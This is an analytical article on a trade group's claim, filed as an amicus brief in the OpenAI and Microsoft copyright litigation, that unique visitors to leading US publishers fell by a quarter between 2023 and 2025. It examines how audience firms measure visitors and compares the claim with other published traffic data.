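# Publisher traffic decline data in the OpenAI copyright litigation

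## The court case and the publishers' filing

Digital Content Next (DCN), a US trade association of online publishers, told a federal court in Manhattan in late October 2026 that unique visitors to leading US online publishers fell by a quarter between 2023 and 2025, and that advertising and overall revenue had started to decline. The court is hearing a group of copyright lawsuits against OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its investor and partner Microsoft, which offers a similar assistant called Copilot. News organisations and book authors accuse the two companies of copying their work without permission to build these products. The companies reply that the copying is fair use, a rule of US law that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts decide whether copying is fair use by weighing four statutory factors. Visitor counts are relevant mainly to the fourth, the effect of the copying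 on the market for the copied work.

### How the lawsuits reached one judge

Two of the best-known complaints date from late 2023. The Authors Guild, an advocacy organisation for writers, sued OpenAI that September (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026). The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December. The newspaper put the damage to publishers in the billions of dollars (Bergen, *New York Times sues OpenAI and Microsoft for training their AI*, 2023).

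Three digital outlets, The Intercept, Raw Story and AlterNet, followed the Times in suing in February 2024. *Digital news outlets file lawsuit against OpenAI* (Bauder, 2024) described their claims as nearly identical to those of the Times. Eight newspapers owned by the investment firm Alden, including the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and the Denver Post, sued two months later. Axios' *Major U.S. newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for copyright infringement* (2024) noted that the Financial Times, the Associated Press and Axel Springer had instead signed deals with AI companies for millions of dollars a year.

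In April 2025 the federal courts gathered a dozen of these cases into a multidistrict litigation (MDL), which puts separate lawsuits with common facts before one judge for the stages before trial. Judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York presides over the MDL, named *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The same month, the court ruled on which of the news publishers' claims could go forward. *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025), a case note by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, reports that the court allowed the claims of direct and contributory copyright infringement to proceed and dismissed those of unfair competition.

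Five groups of news plaintiffs are now before Stein: the Times, the Alden newspapers, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting (which operates Mother Jones and Reveal) and Ziff Davis (which owns CNET, PCMag, Mashable and IGN). Ziff Davis sued in April 2025. Raw Story and AlterNet are not among them because a court dismissed their case in November 2024, finding that they had not shown an injury of their own, as a plaintiff must do to have standing.

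These publishers do not all depend on visitors in the same way. The Times has more than 12 million subscribers. Ziff Davis mostly has no paywalls, and Judge Stein's *Opinion and Order* (2025) in its case says the company reports earning money from advertising, content licensing, syndication, and commissions when a reader buys something through a link in a product review. A reader who never visits sees no advertisements and clicks no such links. A subscription newspaper may lose no money that month when the same reader stays away, but it loses a chance to sell a subscription.

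### What the motions of September 2026 ask

On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and the news plaintiffs each asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. A judge may grant it only if no material fact is genuinely in dispute and the law favours one side. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, describes the requests in detail in *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million-article copyright case* (2026).

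OpenAI wants a ruling that fair use covers both the training of its models and Browse, the function ChatGPT uses to look up web pages. If the court rejects fair use for Browse, OpenAI argues that it had an implied licence to copy from publishers who had not yet excluded its crawler, which they could do with a short entry in a file called robots.txt. It also asks Stein to reject a separate claim that it stripped copyright notices from the articles. Microsoft seeks judgment on all the claims the Times and the Alden newspapers have brought against it.

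The publishers ask the court to find liability at five stages of copying. Four are acquisition, training, grounding (their term for fetching pages to support an answer) and outputs; the fifth is redacted. Grounding and outputs are the stages closest to a reader's decision whether to visit a news site. On these two, the publishers seek judgment only against Microsoft, over Copilot, because they consider the issue not ready for decision against OpenAI until the court rules on a pending motion for sanctions. OpenAI is asking for a ruling in its own favour on Browse.

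The plaintiffs assert rights in more than 10.8 million works. OpenAI says the plaintiffs' own experts place 6.3 million of these in the training data. The Times contributes just over six million articles, dated from 1928 to 2024, and OpenAI says more than 95 per cent of them appeared before it was founded in late 2015. Most visitors to a publisher's site are looking for recent material, so its monthly visitor count is a rather indirect measure of what has happened to the market for most of these articles.

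Both sides have hired economists to argue about traffic, but most of the traffic figures and revenue comparisons are redacted in the public versions of the motions. As a result, an industry-wide number such as DCN's is more prominent in public discussion than it needs to be in court, where Stein can read the unredacted figures.

The judge had not ruled by 11 November 2026, when Hendrix wrote that he would soon take up the fair-use question. Both defendants have requested oral argument. In early November the court had not yet set a date, and a last round of briefs was due on the 6th. In *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, Axios expected a decision "in the coming months" on whether the case, or key portions of it, should go to trial in 2027. The article discloses that Axios has a licensing agreement with OpenAI.

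### The four fair-use factors

The Copyright Act tells a court to consider four factors, and the court weighs them together.

1. The purpose and character of the use, which covers whether the copying is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it gives the work a new purpose or character.
2. The nature of the copied work, since factual material gets thinner protection than fiction does (OpenAI's motion picks out a set of sports results from 1941 and a day's snow totals in Colorado).
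3. The amount of the work that the copier took, and how important that part was to the whole.
4. The effect of the use, in the words of the statute, "upon the potential market for or value of the copyrighted work".

Fair use is a defence, so OpenAI and Microsoft have to establish it. The parties dispute how far a general loss of visitors counts under the fourth factor.

### Training, retrieval and the answer on the screen

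"Copying" covers several acts in this litigation, and a lost visitor has a different bearing on each.

Training adjusts a model's parameters on a large body of text before anyone uses the model. OpenAI assembled training datasets from the web and drew on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It also obtained a research corpus of more than 1.8 million Times articles published between 1987 and 2007, under a licence that the plaintiffs say allowed only non-commercial work. Any loss of readers from news sites comes later, from what the trained model can write, rather than from training itself.

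Retrieval means fetching web pages when a user asks a question, so that the model can base its answer on them. OpenAI added Browse in early 2023 because a model's training data doesn't cover events after the data ends. ChatGPT turns the user's question into a search query, sends it to Microsoft's search engine Bing, receives links and short snippets, and may then request some of the pages in full.

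The third act is displaying an answer. An AI summary is an answer written by a language model and shown above links to web pages or in place of them. If the summary satisfies a reader, the publisher may lose a visit it might have had, which lawyers and economists call substitution. If the reader follows a link from the answer to the publisher's page, that visit is a referral, meaning one that arrives from another service. According to Digiday, a trade publication on media and marketing, the publishers complain that chatbots answer questions with the publishers' own content, take away the reason to visit, and so hurt advertising and subscriptions.

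Several of those who have addressed the court want it to judge AI training separately from the other acts at issue. In a statement supporting OpenAI, the US government asks Stein to consider training as an internal, transformative use and to treat outputs, acquisition and licensing separately, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, makes a similar distinction. Its brief accepts that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use but argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not, according to Rijo (2026), *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*.

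If Stein rules only on training, as the government proposes, a fall in visits is at most evidence of an indirect effect. The fall is more relevant if he rules on retrieval and answers, but someone would still have to link it to ChatGPT or Copilot, because a publisher's total visitor count also reflects changes in search engines, social networks and the news over those years.

### The amicus briefs

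DCN, which is not a party to the case, made its claim in an amicus brief, a written argument that an outsider may submit with the court's permission. Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, counted 52 such briefs by the deadline of 30 October 2026, with 26 supporting the plaintiffs, 18 supporting the defendants and eight supporting neither side. On 6 November Stein approved the filing of 56 briefs.

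The government's document is a "statement of interest." Matthew Sag, a law professor who filed his own brief, explains that federal law lets the Justice Department submit one in a pending case without asking the judge first. Accounts of its date differ by a few days, but the copy in The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) is stamped as filed on 1 September.

Each side has publicised the filings that support it. On 30 October OpenAI published excerpts from 20 submissions in favour of fair use for training. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the post mentioned none filed for the news plaintiffs. The 20 included the government's statement and Sag's brief, which Hendrix lists as supporting neither party. The Copyright Alliance, which supports the plaintiffs, announced in a headline that most of the briefs supported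 its side. Stein can give each brief as much or as little weight as he likes, regardless of these tallies.

Figures in an amicus brief also don't go through the testing that a party's evidence does. Each side in a lawsuit can question the other's experts and ask the judge to exclude their work. In October, Stein struck a study from the evidence after OpenAI argued that the study's author had not disclosed a funding conflict. The study suggested that AI-written books were displacing human-written ones. The author denies the conflict, and the plaintiffs did not oppose OpenAI's motion. DCN's figures have faced no comparable challenge, so a judge has less reason to rely on them for a disputed fact.

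### DCN's interest and its claim

DCN represents publishers whose income depends on people reading their sites, including the Times, the lead news plaintiff. These publishers also have a licensing interest in the outcome, because an AI company has much less reason to pay for articles if training and grounding are fair use. PPC Land argues that such a ruling would remove the publishers' bargaining position in current negotiations. DCN's stake in the result does not make the visitor figures wrong, but DCN chose which figures to present, and the choice of sites and dates can change a percentage considerably.

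Jason Kint, the association's chief executive, set out its view of the case before the brief in *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it* (Kint, 2026), an essay published four days after the summary judgment motions. He calls substitution the point of the litigation and rejects OpenAI's argument that traffic to the Times has grown. Growth in a company's aggregate traffic, he writes, is "the antithesis of the use-specific analysis" that the defendants need for each work they copied. The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to falling totals, and DCN's own figure is an aggregate across many companies.

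Kint has also blamed Google, which is not a defendant in the case, for the industry's losses. He told Digiday that Google was using its search monopoly to "train and substitute" news and entertainment content, and that its conduct was wiping out the market for content creators. A count of total visitors reflects any losses caused by Google's AI summaries as well as any caused by ChatGPT and Copilot.

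The claim is that unique visitors to leading US online publishers fell by a quarter from 2023 to 2025, and that advertising and overall revenue had started to decline. It includes no figure for either revenue decline.

Press coverage of the briefs adds little. Hendrix lists DCN among the plaintiffs' supporters but gives none of its numbers. Published reporting does not specify which publishers count as leading, whether they are all DCN members, who counted the visitors, or whether the comparison is between whole years or single months. It also does not specify whether the one-quarter decline is in the combined total, which a few very large sites could drive, or is a typical publisher's decline. It does not give the size or start date of the revenue decline, or the share of the traffic or revenue loss, if any, that DCN attributes to the two companies in the case.

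## What a fall of a quarter in unique visitors measures

A unique visitor is a person who, by a measurement firm's estimate, opened a site at least once in a given period, usually a month. Someone who reads one article in May and someone who reads the site every morning that month each count once. If DCN compared typical months, its figure means there were 75 unique visitors in 2025 for every 100 in 2023.

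A fall of a quarter over two years is about 13.4 per cent a year at a constant rate. A site that keeps 86.6 per cent of its visitors each year has 0.866 × 0.866, or 75 per cent, of its original number after two years. Halving 25 per cent gives 12.5 per cent, which is slightly too low because the second year's percentage loss applies to a smaller total.

A publisher's servers receive requests from browsers and apps, and a firm has to estimate how many people, or unique visitors, made them.

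### How audience firms estimate unique visitors

Published reporting does not name the firm behind DCN's figure. Comscore, a US company whose audience rankings publishers and advertisers use to compare sites, is a useful example because it has described its method in some detail. The fullest account is a presentation Comscore (2018) prepared for users of its data in Britain, where a separate body, UKOM, oversees the standard. The details may differ in the United States and may have changed since, but Comscore still combines the same two kinds of data.

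One source is a panel of people who let Comscore install software on their devices that records what they do online. On a shared home computer, the software also identifies which household member is browsing. In early 2018, the British panel had about 75,000 people on desktop and laptop computers and 11,500 on phones and tablets. For a recent report on chatbot use, Comscore drew on between 500,000 and one million panel members (Guaglione, 2026, *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT*).

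The other kind of data comes from tags. A tag is a short piece of code that a publisher puts in its pages and apps to send Comscore a record each time someone opens one. Tags measure how heavily people use a site. According to Comscore's tagging guide, the panel adds who those people are and which other sites they visit. Comscore originally ranked sites from the panel alone, and later added the tag data to get a more detailed picture. Because the panel is a sample, it may include very few of a small site's readers. Tags record nearly all use of the pages that carry them, but they count browsers rather than people.

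To recognise a browser that has been there before, a tag uses a cookie, a small file stored in the browser. The 2018 presentation works through an example for desktop computers:

1. The tags record 2.5 million cookies in a month.
2. Comscore removes 400,000 cookies from outside the country and 250,000 from invalid traffic, such as bots, hijacked browsers and data centres. This leaves 1.85 million.
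3. It divides the remainder by the number of cookies per person, which it takes from panel members who used the site. The example implies a ratio of 1.4, and the result is 1,321,429 people.
4. It adds 150,000 people who, judging by the panel, visited only parts of the site that have no tags. The final estimate is just under 1.5 million.

For phones and tablets, Comscore repeats the exercise separately for each operating system and assumes that every device has one user. Many people will appear in both the desktop and mobile totals, so Comscore estimates the overlap with a model built from a smaller set of people whose behaviour it can follow across devices.

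Visitor counts for a group of publishers can also overlap, since the same person may read several of them. If three sites have 10 million visitors each, their combined audience could be anywhere from 10 million to 30 million people. A firm can estimate the actual figure from panel data on which sites the same people visit.

When ChatGPT fetches an article to answer a question, the request comes from a machine rather than the user's browser, so the step 2 filter for bots and data centres should discard it. The person who reads ChatGPT's answer counts as a unique visitor only if they click through to the article.

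### Visits, page views and time spent

Audience firms also report visits (separate sessions on a site), page views (pages opened) and time spent. Suppose a woman uses a news site on only one day in May. She reads two pages over breakfast and three more that evening, spending 14 minutes on the site in all. For May, she counts as one unique visitor with two visits and five page views. If she used her phone in the morning and a laptop in the evening, a firm that failed to link the devices would count her as two visitors.

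 Her own total is five page views, however many devices the firm thinks she has.

Unique visitors and page views can change by very different amounts. A hypothetical site has 30 million regular readers, who each view ten pages a month, and 10 million occasional visitors, who each view 1.5. Its monthly totals are 40 million unique visitors and 315 million page views, 300 million of them from regular readers. The table shows how different kinds of loss affect both totals.

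| Change at the invented site | Unique visitors | Page views |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 million | 315 million |
| All ten million occasional visitors leave | 30 million (−25%) | 300 million (−4.8%) |
| A quarter of each group leaves | 30 million (−25%) | 236 million (−25%) |
| Ten million regular readers leave | 30 million (−25%) | 215 million (−31.7%) |
| Nobody leaves, but regulars view 7.5 pages each | 40 million (no change) | 240 million (−23.8%) |

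If unique visitors to this site fall by a quarter, page views could therefore fall by between 5 and 32 per cent, even if the remaining visitors keep the same habits. Advertising income depends more on page views than on visitor numbers, so this difference also affects how much income the site loses.

AI answers could plausibly produce either extreme of the table. An AI summary can easily replace the visit of someone who comes from a search engine once a month to check a single fact. Losing many such people would cut unique visitors sharply but page views only slightly. If a regular reader starts asking ChatGPT about half the stories she used to open, the publisher loses half her page views, but she still counts as one unique visitor. Visits and page views therefore measure the substitution that the publishers complain of more closely than unique visitors do.

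### Deleted cookies, privacy changes and apps

A reader who clears her cookies every week can be counted as four or five browsers in a month. Comscore tries to correct for this by dividing by the number of cookies per person, and says that deleting or blocking cookies does not affect its estimates of audience size. That holds only if panel members clear their cookies about as often as everyone else. They may not, since they volunteered to have their browsing monitored. NCCOR, a US childhood obesity research collaboration that catalogues data sources, warns that the panel's members select themselves and so may not represent the US population. In Britain, Comscore weights its panel by demographic group and by how heavily people use the internet, but neither directly measures how often they delete or block cookies.

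Any error in the ratio produces an error in the estimate. In the desktop example, using a ratio of 1.5 instead of 1.4 would lower the number of people Comscore derives from tags by 6.7 per cent. Such an error distorts a percentage change mainly when it grows or shrinks between the two dates, because an error that stays the same from year to year mostly cancels out.

Browser makers gave measurement firms a reason to change their methods in the middle of DCN's period. Comscore's tags had relied on third-party cookies, which belong to a company other than the site the reader is visiting and so can identify the same browser on many sites. Google planned to remove these cookies from Chrome, starting in January 2024 and finishing in the third quarter. In response, Comscore asked publishers to supply identifiers of their own, such as scrambled email addresses or subscriber numbers, so that it could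 model how each publisher's identifiers correspond to people. If a publisher did not update its tags, Comscore might measure it from the panel alone, or leave it out if too few panel members visited.

Comscore intended to bring publishers into its main audience reports under the new method during 2024. According to Comscore's *#RIPGRPs*, Google announced on 22 July 2024 that it was abandoning its plan. Comscore's guide for publishers describes the intended switch but does not show which publishers switched, or when. If DCN's numbers come from Comscore, some publishers' visitors may have been counted by one method in 2023 and another in 2025, which could have raised or lowered their figures.

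Apps further complicate the comparison. According to its guide, Comscore uses other identifiers for apps, including advertising IDs, so it measures a reader differently once they switch from a publisher's website to its app. When people read an article inside another company's app, Comscore may depend on data from that company. Comscore says it has also started to include social-media audiences in its rankings for publishers that activate the option. A publisher that activated it between the two dates could report a larger audience without gaining readers on its own site.

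Sampling error is proportionally smaller for big publishers. The British panel of 2018 included about 4,600 iPhone users. A site with no tags that reached 2 per cent of iPhone users would have had roughly 92 of them in the panel, and random variation alone could make its estimate about 20 per cent too high or too low. For a site reaching 30 per cent, the margin would be about 4 per cent. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain a fall of a quarter across many leading publishers. A change of method could explain more of it, but publishers have their own traffic records and would probably notice if a measurement firm wrongly removed a quarter of their audience.

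### What would be needed to check DCN's figure

An outsider would need six pieces of information to check the figure:

- Who supplied the data, and whether the same supplier and method cover both years. Comscore alone offers more than one kind of count. Its tag-only service, Comscore Direct, makes no statistical projection to a population, as Comscore explains, so its totals are not comparable with panel-based estimates.
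- Which publishers DCN chose, and when it chose them. In October 2026, visits to the New York Times were up 11 per cent while those to the Indian site News18 were down 58 per cent, reports Rijo (2026), in *NYT traffic gains 11% as only 10 of top 50 English-language news*. A list of the largest publishers of 2023 will also include some that were having an unusually good year and would have slipped back anyway.
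- Whether the quarter is a change in a sum, an average or a median. Suppose one publisher falls from 100 million visitors to 60 million and two others stay at 20 million each. Their summed visitors fall by 29 per cent, the average of their three percentage changes is −13 per cent, and the median change is zero.
- Which months DCN compared. From December 2023 to January 2025 is 13 months, and a fall of a quarter over that time is a rate of 23 per cent a year. From January 2023 to December 2025 is 35 months, and the rate is 9 per cent. The news matters too: visits to about 100 top US news sites peaked in November 2024, the month of the presidential election, in the data published by Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks*.
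- How DCN treated mergers and sales. Comscore keeps what it calls a dictionary, which assigns each site and app to an owner and a brand. If a publisher with 30 million visitors buys one with 20 million, and ten million people read both, two entries adding up to 50 million become a single entry of 40 million. The sum falls by a fifth without anyone having stopped reading.
- Whether the count includes apps, social media and articles on other companies' platforms. If it covers only websites, a reader who switched to a publisher's app looks the same as one who left.

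Published reporting answers none of these.

However, one clue about the third item comes from a separate case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, in which DCN filed a brief in April 2026. PPC Land's *Why major publishers are backing Amazon against Perplexity's AI spoofing* (2026) put the combined audience of DCN's members at 259 million unique visitors, or 95 per cent of the US online population, which implies an online population of about 273 million. If the combined audience had fallen by a quarter to 259 million, it would have started at about 345 million, some 70 million more people than were online.

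If the April count is current, the number of different people who read at least one DCN member cannot have fallen by a quarter. PPC Land does not say when the count was made, and an old count would be much weaker evidence. DCN could also have meant a smaller group of publishers whose combined audience did shrink by that much.

The fall of a quarter is more probably a change in the publishers' separate audiences, either added together or averaged. Such a fall can happen even if nobody stops reading the publishers' sites altogether. If 100 million people each read four publishers a month in 2023 and three in 2025, the separate audiences add up to 400 million in the first year and 300 million in the second, a fall of 25 per cent. This is a real loss for the publishers, but it doesn't mean that a quarter of Americans have given up on their sites.

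### Why two dates cannot identify a cause

Even if DCN released all the missing details and they confirmed the fall, the figure would only measure the difference in unique visitors between two years. Attributing the fall to AI would also require an estimate of how many visitors the publishers would have had in 2025 without AI.

AI's effect on a site's traffic could be much smaller or larger than the observed fall of 25 per cent, depending on how many visitors the site would have had without AI. Suppose a site had 100 visitors in 2023 and 75 in 2025. If its audience had been shrinking by 10 per cent a year for other reasons, it would have had 81 visitors in 2025 without AI, so AI reduced the number by 6, or about 7 per cent. If big news stories would otherwise have raised the number to 110, AI reduced it by 35, or nearly a third.

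Starting the comparison in 2023 adds to the difficulty because it leaves out any year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Monthly figures going back several years would be more useful, because they could show whether the decline was already under way and whether it steepened when a particular AI product arrived.

Other companies also changed their products in the same period. Fischer points out that in 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its ordinary search results, and Meta greatly expanded its AI assistant. Neither company is a defendant in the case. She also reports that direct traffic to publishers has fallen by 25 per cent. Direct visitors typically type in a site's address or use a bookmark rather than search, so a search summary would not divert them. Some may now ask a chatbot for the news and others may be reading less of it, but a total count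 of visitors cannot separate the two.

A comparison group would help show how much of the fall ChatGPT caused. Suppose unique visitors fell by 25 per cent at publishers whose articles ChatGPT often uses in its answers, and by 18 per cent at similar publishers whose articles it rarely uses. The seven-point gap would be better evidence of ChatGPT's effect than either fall alone, provided that visitor numbers in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same percentage. An experiment avoids that assumption by randomly choosing which users see AI summaries.

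## Other counts of publisher traffic

Several other organisations have published figures on traffic to news sites and other publishers since 2023. They count visits, page views or referrals, not unique visitors to DCN's members. Most of their figures show a fall of a quarter only if the comparison starts at the 2024 traffic peak or runs into 2026.

### Who counts what

Many of the figures come from Similarweb, a company that estimates website visits by tracking the browsing of a panel of people on computers and phones. Press Gazette, a British trade publication on journalism, uses Similarweb data to rank news sites every month. *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third* (Tobitt, 2026) reports Press Gazette's August 2026 review of the previous three years, which covers the 50 news sites with the most US visits in July 2026. The Axios article by Fischer also uses Similarweb data,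 for about 100 US news sites.

Chartbeat, which sells analytics software to publishers, counts page views directly on its clients' sites rather than estimating them from a panel. However, its clients are not a random sample of publishers, and many are outside the United States. Chartbeat gives its own account in *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026). It also supplied data on more than 2,500 sites to the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at Oxford University. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) gives those results for the world and for the US.

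*US publishers see traffic boost for breaking news from Google Discover* (Tobitt, 2026) reports Define Media Group's figures for 64 US publishers. Define Media Group advises publishers on search, and its figures come from Google Search Console, which shows a site's owner how many people clicked through from Google's results. DCN surveyed its members in 2025 about their referrals from Google.

The audience research company SparkToro obtained Similarweb's estimates of visits to the million most visited sites on the web. *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users* (Rijo, 2026) describes the method and its limits.

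| Sample | Unit | Period | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest US news sites | Visits | July 2023 to July 2026 | −18% | Tobitt |
| Ten largest US news sites | Visits | July 2024 to July 2026 | −32% | Tobitt |
| 50 largest US news sites | Visits | July 2023 to July 2026 | about −22% | Tobitt |
| 50 largest US news sites | Visits | July 2024 to July 2026 | −37% | Tobitt |
| About 100 US news sites | Visits | November 2024 to summer 2026 | about −30% | Fischer |
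| Chartbeat clients worldwide | Weekly page views | 2024 to 2025 | −6% | Chartbeat |
| 2,500+ Chartbeat sites worldwide | All external referrals | May 2023 to November 2025 | −24% | Tobitt |
| 2,500+ Chartbeat sites worldwide | Google search referrals | November 2024 to November 2025 | −33% | Tobitt |
| Chartbeat sites, US only | Google search referrals | November 2024 to November 2025 | −38% | Tobitt |
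| 64 US publishers | Clicks from Google search | Early 2024 to early 2026 | −42% | Tobitt |
| DCN members | Google referrals | Eight weeks in May and June 2025, against a year earlier | −10% (median) | DCN |
| Million most visited sites | Visits | Early 2022 to third quarter of 2026 | −12% | Rijo |

### What Axios' 47.6 million measures

Fischer puts US traffic to the 100 or so news sites at 47.6 million visits in July 2026, down from peaks above 70 million in 2024. A chart in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows the same 47.6 million for August instead of July, down 30 per cent from a peak of about 68 million in November 2024.

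The 47.6 million cannot be a combined monthly total. CNN alone had 48.4 million visits from search in July 2026, according to Tobitt, and the New York Times had 406.3 million visits from all sources. It is also unlikely to be a combined daily total, because Press Gazette's 50 sites had 3.1 billion visits that month, or 100 million a day.

The figure of 47.6 million fits much better as an average per site. Press Gazette's 50 sites averaged 62 million visits each, and a list twice as long would include smaller sites, which would lower the average. Another Axios chart shows more than ten million referrals a month from search, or at least a fifth of 47.6 million. This is compatible with Press Gazette's data, where search supplies 30 per cent of a site's traffic on average. The percentage fall is the same for a sum as for an average, provided the list of sites doesn't change.

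### Whether the counts show a fall of a quarter by 2025

Press Gazette's figures allow a fairly direct check, although the article does not make the comparison. Visits to the ten largest sites in July 2026 were 18 per cent lower than in July 2023 and 15 per cent lower than in July 2025. If the July 2026 total is 100, the total was about 122 in July 2023 and 118 in July 2025, a fall of only about 4 per cent between those two months. The same calculation for the next ten sites gives a fall of about 7 per cent.

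Total visits to the 50 sites rose from 4 billion in July 2023 to 4.9 billion in July 2024, then fell to 3.1 billion in July 2026. The overall fall of about 22 per cent is close to DCN's figure but took a year longer.

These numbers probably understate the losses. Press Gazette chose the sites that were largest in July 2026, so, as Tobitt points out, the totals omit sites that used to be bigger and have since dropped off the list. The top ten also includes Substack, a newsletter platform used by many independent writers, whose visits rose by 179 per cent in three years. A list of the largest publishers of 2023 would show a steeper fall, but the fall would be 25 per cent instead of 4 only if the missing sites were large and had lost much of their traffic.

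Chartbeat counted an average of 7.64 billion page views a week in 2024 and 7.19 billion in 2025. That 6 per cent fall is also far less than a quarter, and the company calls it normal fluctuation after a year of elections. Its report has no figure for 2023, so it covers only half of DCN's period.

The 24 per cent fall in external referrals between May 2023 and November 2025 is the count closest to DCN's in both size and dates. Referrals exclude direct visits and clicks within a site, and clicks within a site alone account for about 40 per cent of page views at Chartbeat's news clients.

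DCN's figure could still be right, since a loss of occasional readers from Google and Facebook would reduce unique visitors much more than visits. But this explanation has limits. If the same sites lost 25 per cent of their visitors but only 4 per cent of their visits, average visits per visitor would have risen by 28 per cent.

Chartbeat's data gives little sign that readers have become more devoted. Fischer reports that average engaged time across Chartbeat's network fell from 26.7 seconds in 2024 to 24.3 seconds in the first half of 2026, and that 40 per cent of desktop visitors no longer scroll. But Jill Nicholson, Chartbeat's marketing chief, suggests that some of the decline in scrolling may come from loyal readers who arrive through newsletters.

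A more likely explanation is that the counts cover different kinds of sites. DCN's members include entertainment publishers, and pages of general advice and information have lost far more search traffic than breaking news has. A fall of a quarter by 2025 is possible for a broad group of publishers on the published evidence, but the visit counts do not support it for the largest US news sites.

### Which channels lost traffic

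The steepest recent losses are in search. Referrals from Google search to US sites in Chartbeat's network fell by 38 per cent in the year to November 2025, but were then only 22 per cent below their May 2023 level. They must therefore have risen by about 26 per cent between May 2023 and November 2024, so a large part of the one-year fall reversed that earlier rise.

Search traffic to the biggest news sites held up even longer. Applying the earlier calculation to Tobitt's search figures gives about 6 per cent more visits from search to the ten largest sites in July 2025 than in July 2023, and about 2 per cent more to the next ten. Chartbeat found that referrals from Google dropped most noticeably from the middle of 2025. If DCN compared whole years, only the last months of its period include that part of the drop.

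Define Media Group's clients averaged 1.7 billion search clicks a quarter up to the first quarter of 2024. Clicks fell by 16 per cent in the next quarter, when Google introduced AI Overviews in the US, and did not recover. They fell again after Google expanded the feature in May 2025. This early and lasting loss fits AI Overviews as a cause better than the late decline at the largest news sites does. But Define's clients had hired a search consultancy, so they may have depended on search more than most publishers.

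DCN's own survey found a smaller loss, a median of 10 per cent. It compares May and June 2025, before most of the decline in Chartbeat's data, with the same weeks of 2024, before the busiest months of the election campaign.

Search accounts for less than half of the visits that the 50 largest sites have lost since the peak. In July 2024, it supplied an average of 32 per cent of their traffic, which would be about 1.6 billion of their 4.9 billion visits. Search visits then fell by 42 per cent, a loss of nearly 0.7 billion. The sites lost 1.8 billion visits in all, so more than 1.1 billion of those had come by other routes. These estimates are approximate because the 32 per cent is an average of the sites' shares, which gives a small site as much weight as CNN.

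Direct traffic is one of those other routes. The 25 per cent fall that Fischer reports appears to run from 2023 to 2026, a year longer than DCN's period. Search Engine Journal's *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* reports a similar decline in Similarweb data on 15 mostly British publishers. Over three years, direct traffic fell by 33.1 per cent at popular titles, 23.4 per cent at premium ones and 19.9 per cent in public service media.

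Chartbeat disagrees, describing traffic from most channels as stable over 2024 and 2025, with search as the exception. Part of the disagreement may be about units, since a few loyal readers who open many pages can keep direct page views steady while direct visits fall. Chartbeat also separates out visitors who arrive from emails, apps and messages without a record of their source, a category it calls dark social. Another firm might count some of these visitors as direct. Dark social's share of traffic rose from 7 per cent in 2024 to 10 per cent in January 2026.

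Referrals from social media to the 100 largest news sites worldwide fell by about 30 per cent in three years, according to Axios (2025). Chatbots have replaced very little of the traffic publishers lost.

Fischer names a few channels that grew: email, links from affiliate partners and paid search, which rose by 160 per cent from 2023. With paid search, a publisher buys an advertisement in Google's results to attract a reader it might once have reached for free. That reader still counts as a unique visitor, so a visitor count doesn't show the extra cost.

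### Explanations other than AI

Facebook and X, formerly Twitter, turned away from news early in DCN's period. Axios' *Social media traffic to top news sites craters* (2023) reported that referrals from both collapsed over the year to October 2023. Majid's *Facebook's referral traffic for publishers down 50% in 12 months* (2024) reported that Facebook referrals fell by 50 per cent in the year to May 2024. Google had not yet introduced AI Overviews to all US users, so search summaries cannot have caused that loss.

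The drop in Facebook referrals fits the timing of a comparison between 2023 and 2025, but it may be too small to explain the fall in publisher traffic. In November 2025, Facebook referrals were 43 per cent below their level in May 2023. A site that got a tenth of its traffic from Facebook in 2023 would have lost about 4 per cent of its total. Most sites would have to have depended on Facebook much more than that for it to explain a fall of a quarter. Social media also cannot account for the losses after 2024, because Facebook started showing more news again in January 2025 and its referrals to US publishers rose by 23 per cent in the year to November.

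The presidential election explains much of the drop from 2024. In July 2024, when a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump and Joe Biden withdrew from the race, visits to the 50 largest sites were 23 per cent higher than a year earlier. USA Today reached 203.5 million visits in November and lost 29.4 per cent of its traffic in December. Yet Press Gazette's *Top 50 news websites in the US* (2025) shows that 32 of the 50 sites still had more visits in December 2024 than in December 2023.

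Comparisons that begin in the summer or autumn of 2024 therefore exaggerate the long-term decline. DCN's comparison avoids this problem because it starts in 2023, before the 2024 peak, and neither 2023 nor 2025 had a national election.

Changes in Google's rankings can move traffic between sites and between types of article. An update in December 2025 made many major publishers less visible in ordinary search results but increased their traffic from Google Discover, a feed of articles in Google's phone apps. The update came at the very end of the period DCN measured, so it can have had almost no effect on DCN's figure. Google adjusts its rankings several times a year, and earlier changes may have mattered more, but the published counts do not isolate their effects.

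Define's breakdown by type of article gives better evidence on whether the election or changes in search caused the fall. Among 15 of its larger clients, search traffic to how-to guides, explainers and product reviews fell by 40 per cent from November 2024 to early 2026, while web search traffic to breaking news rose by 2 per cent. If the end of the election had caused the fall, traffic to breaking news should have fallen most. The pattern is consistent with AI summaries answering the simpler questions, but a ranking change that favoured news over guides could also produce it.

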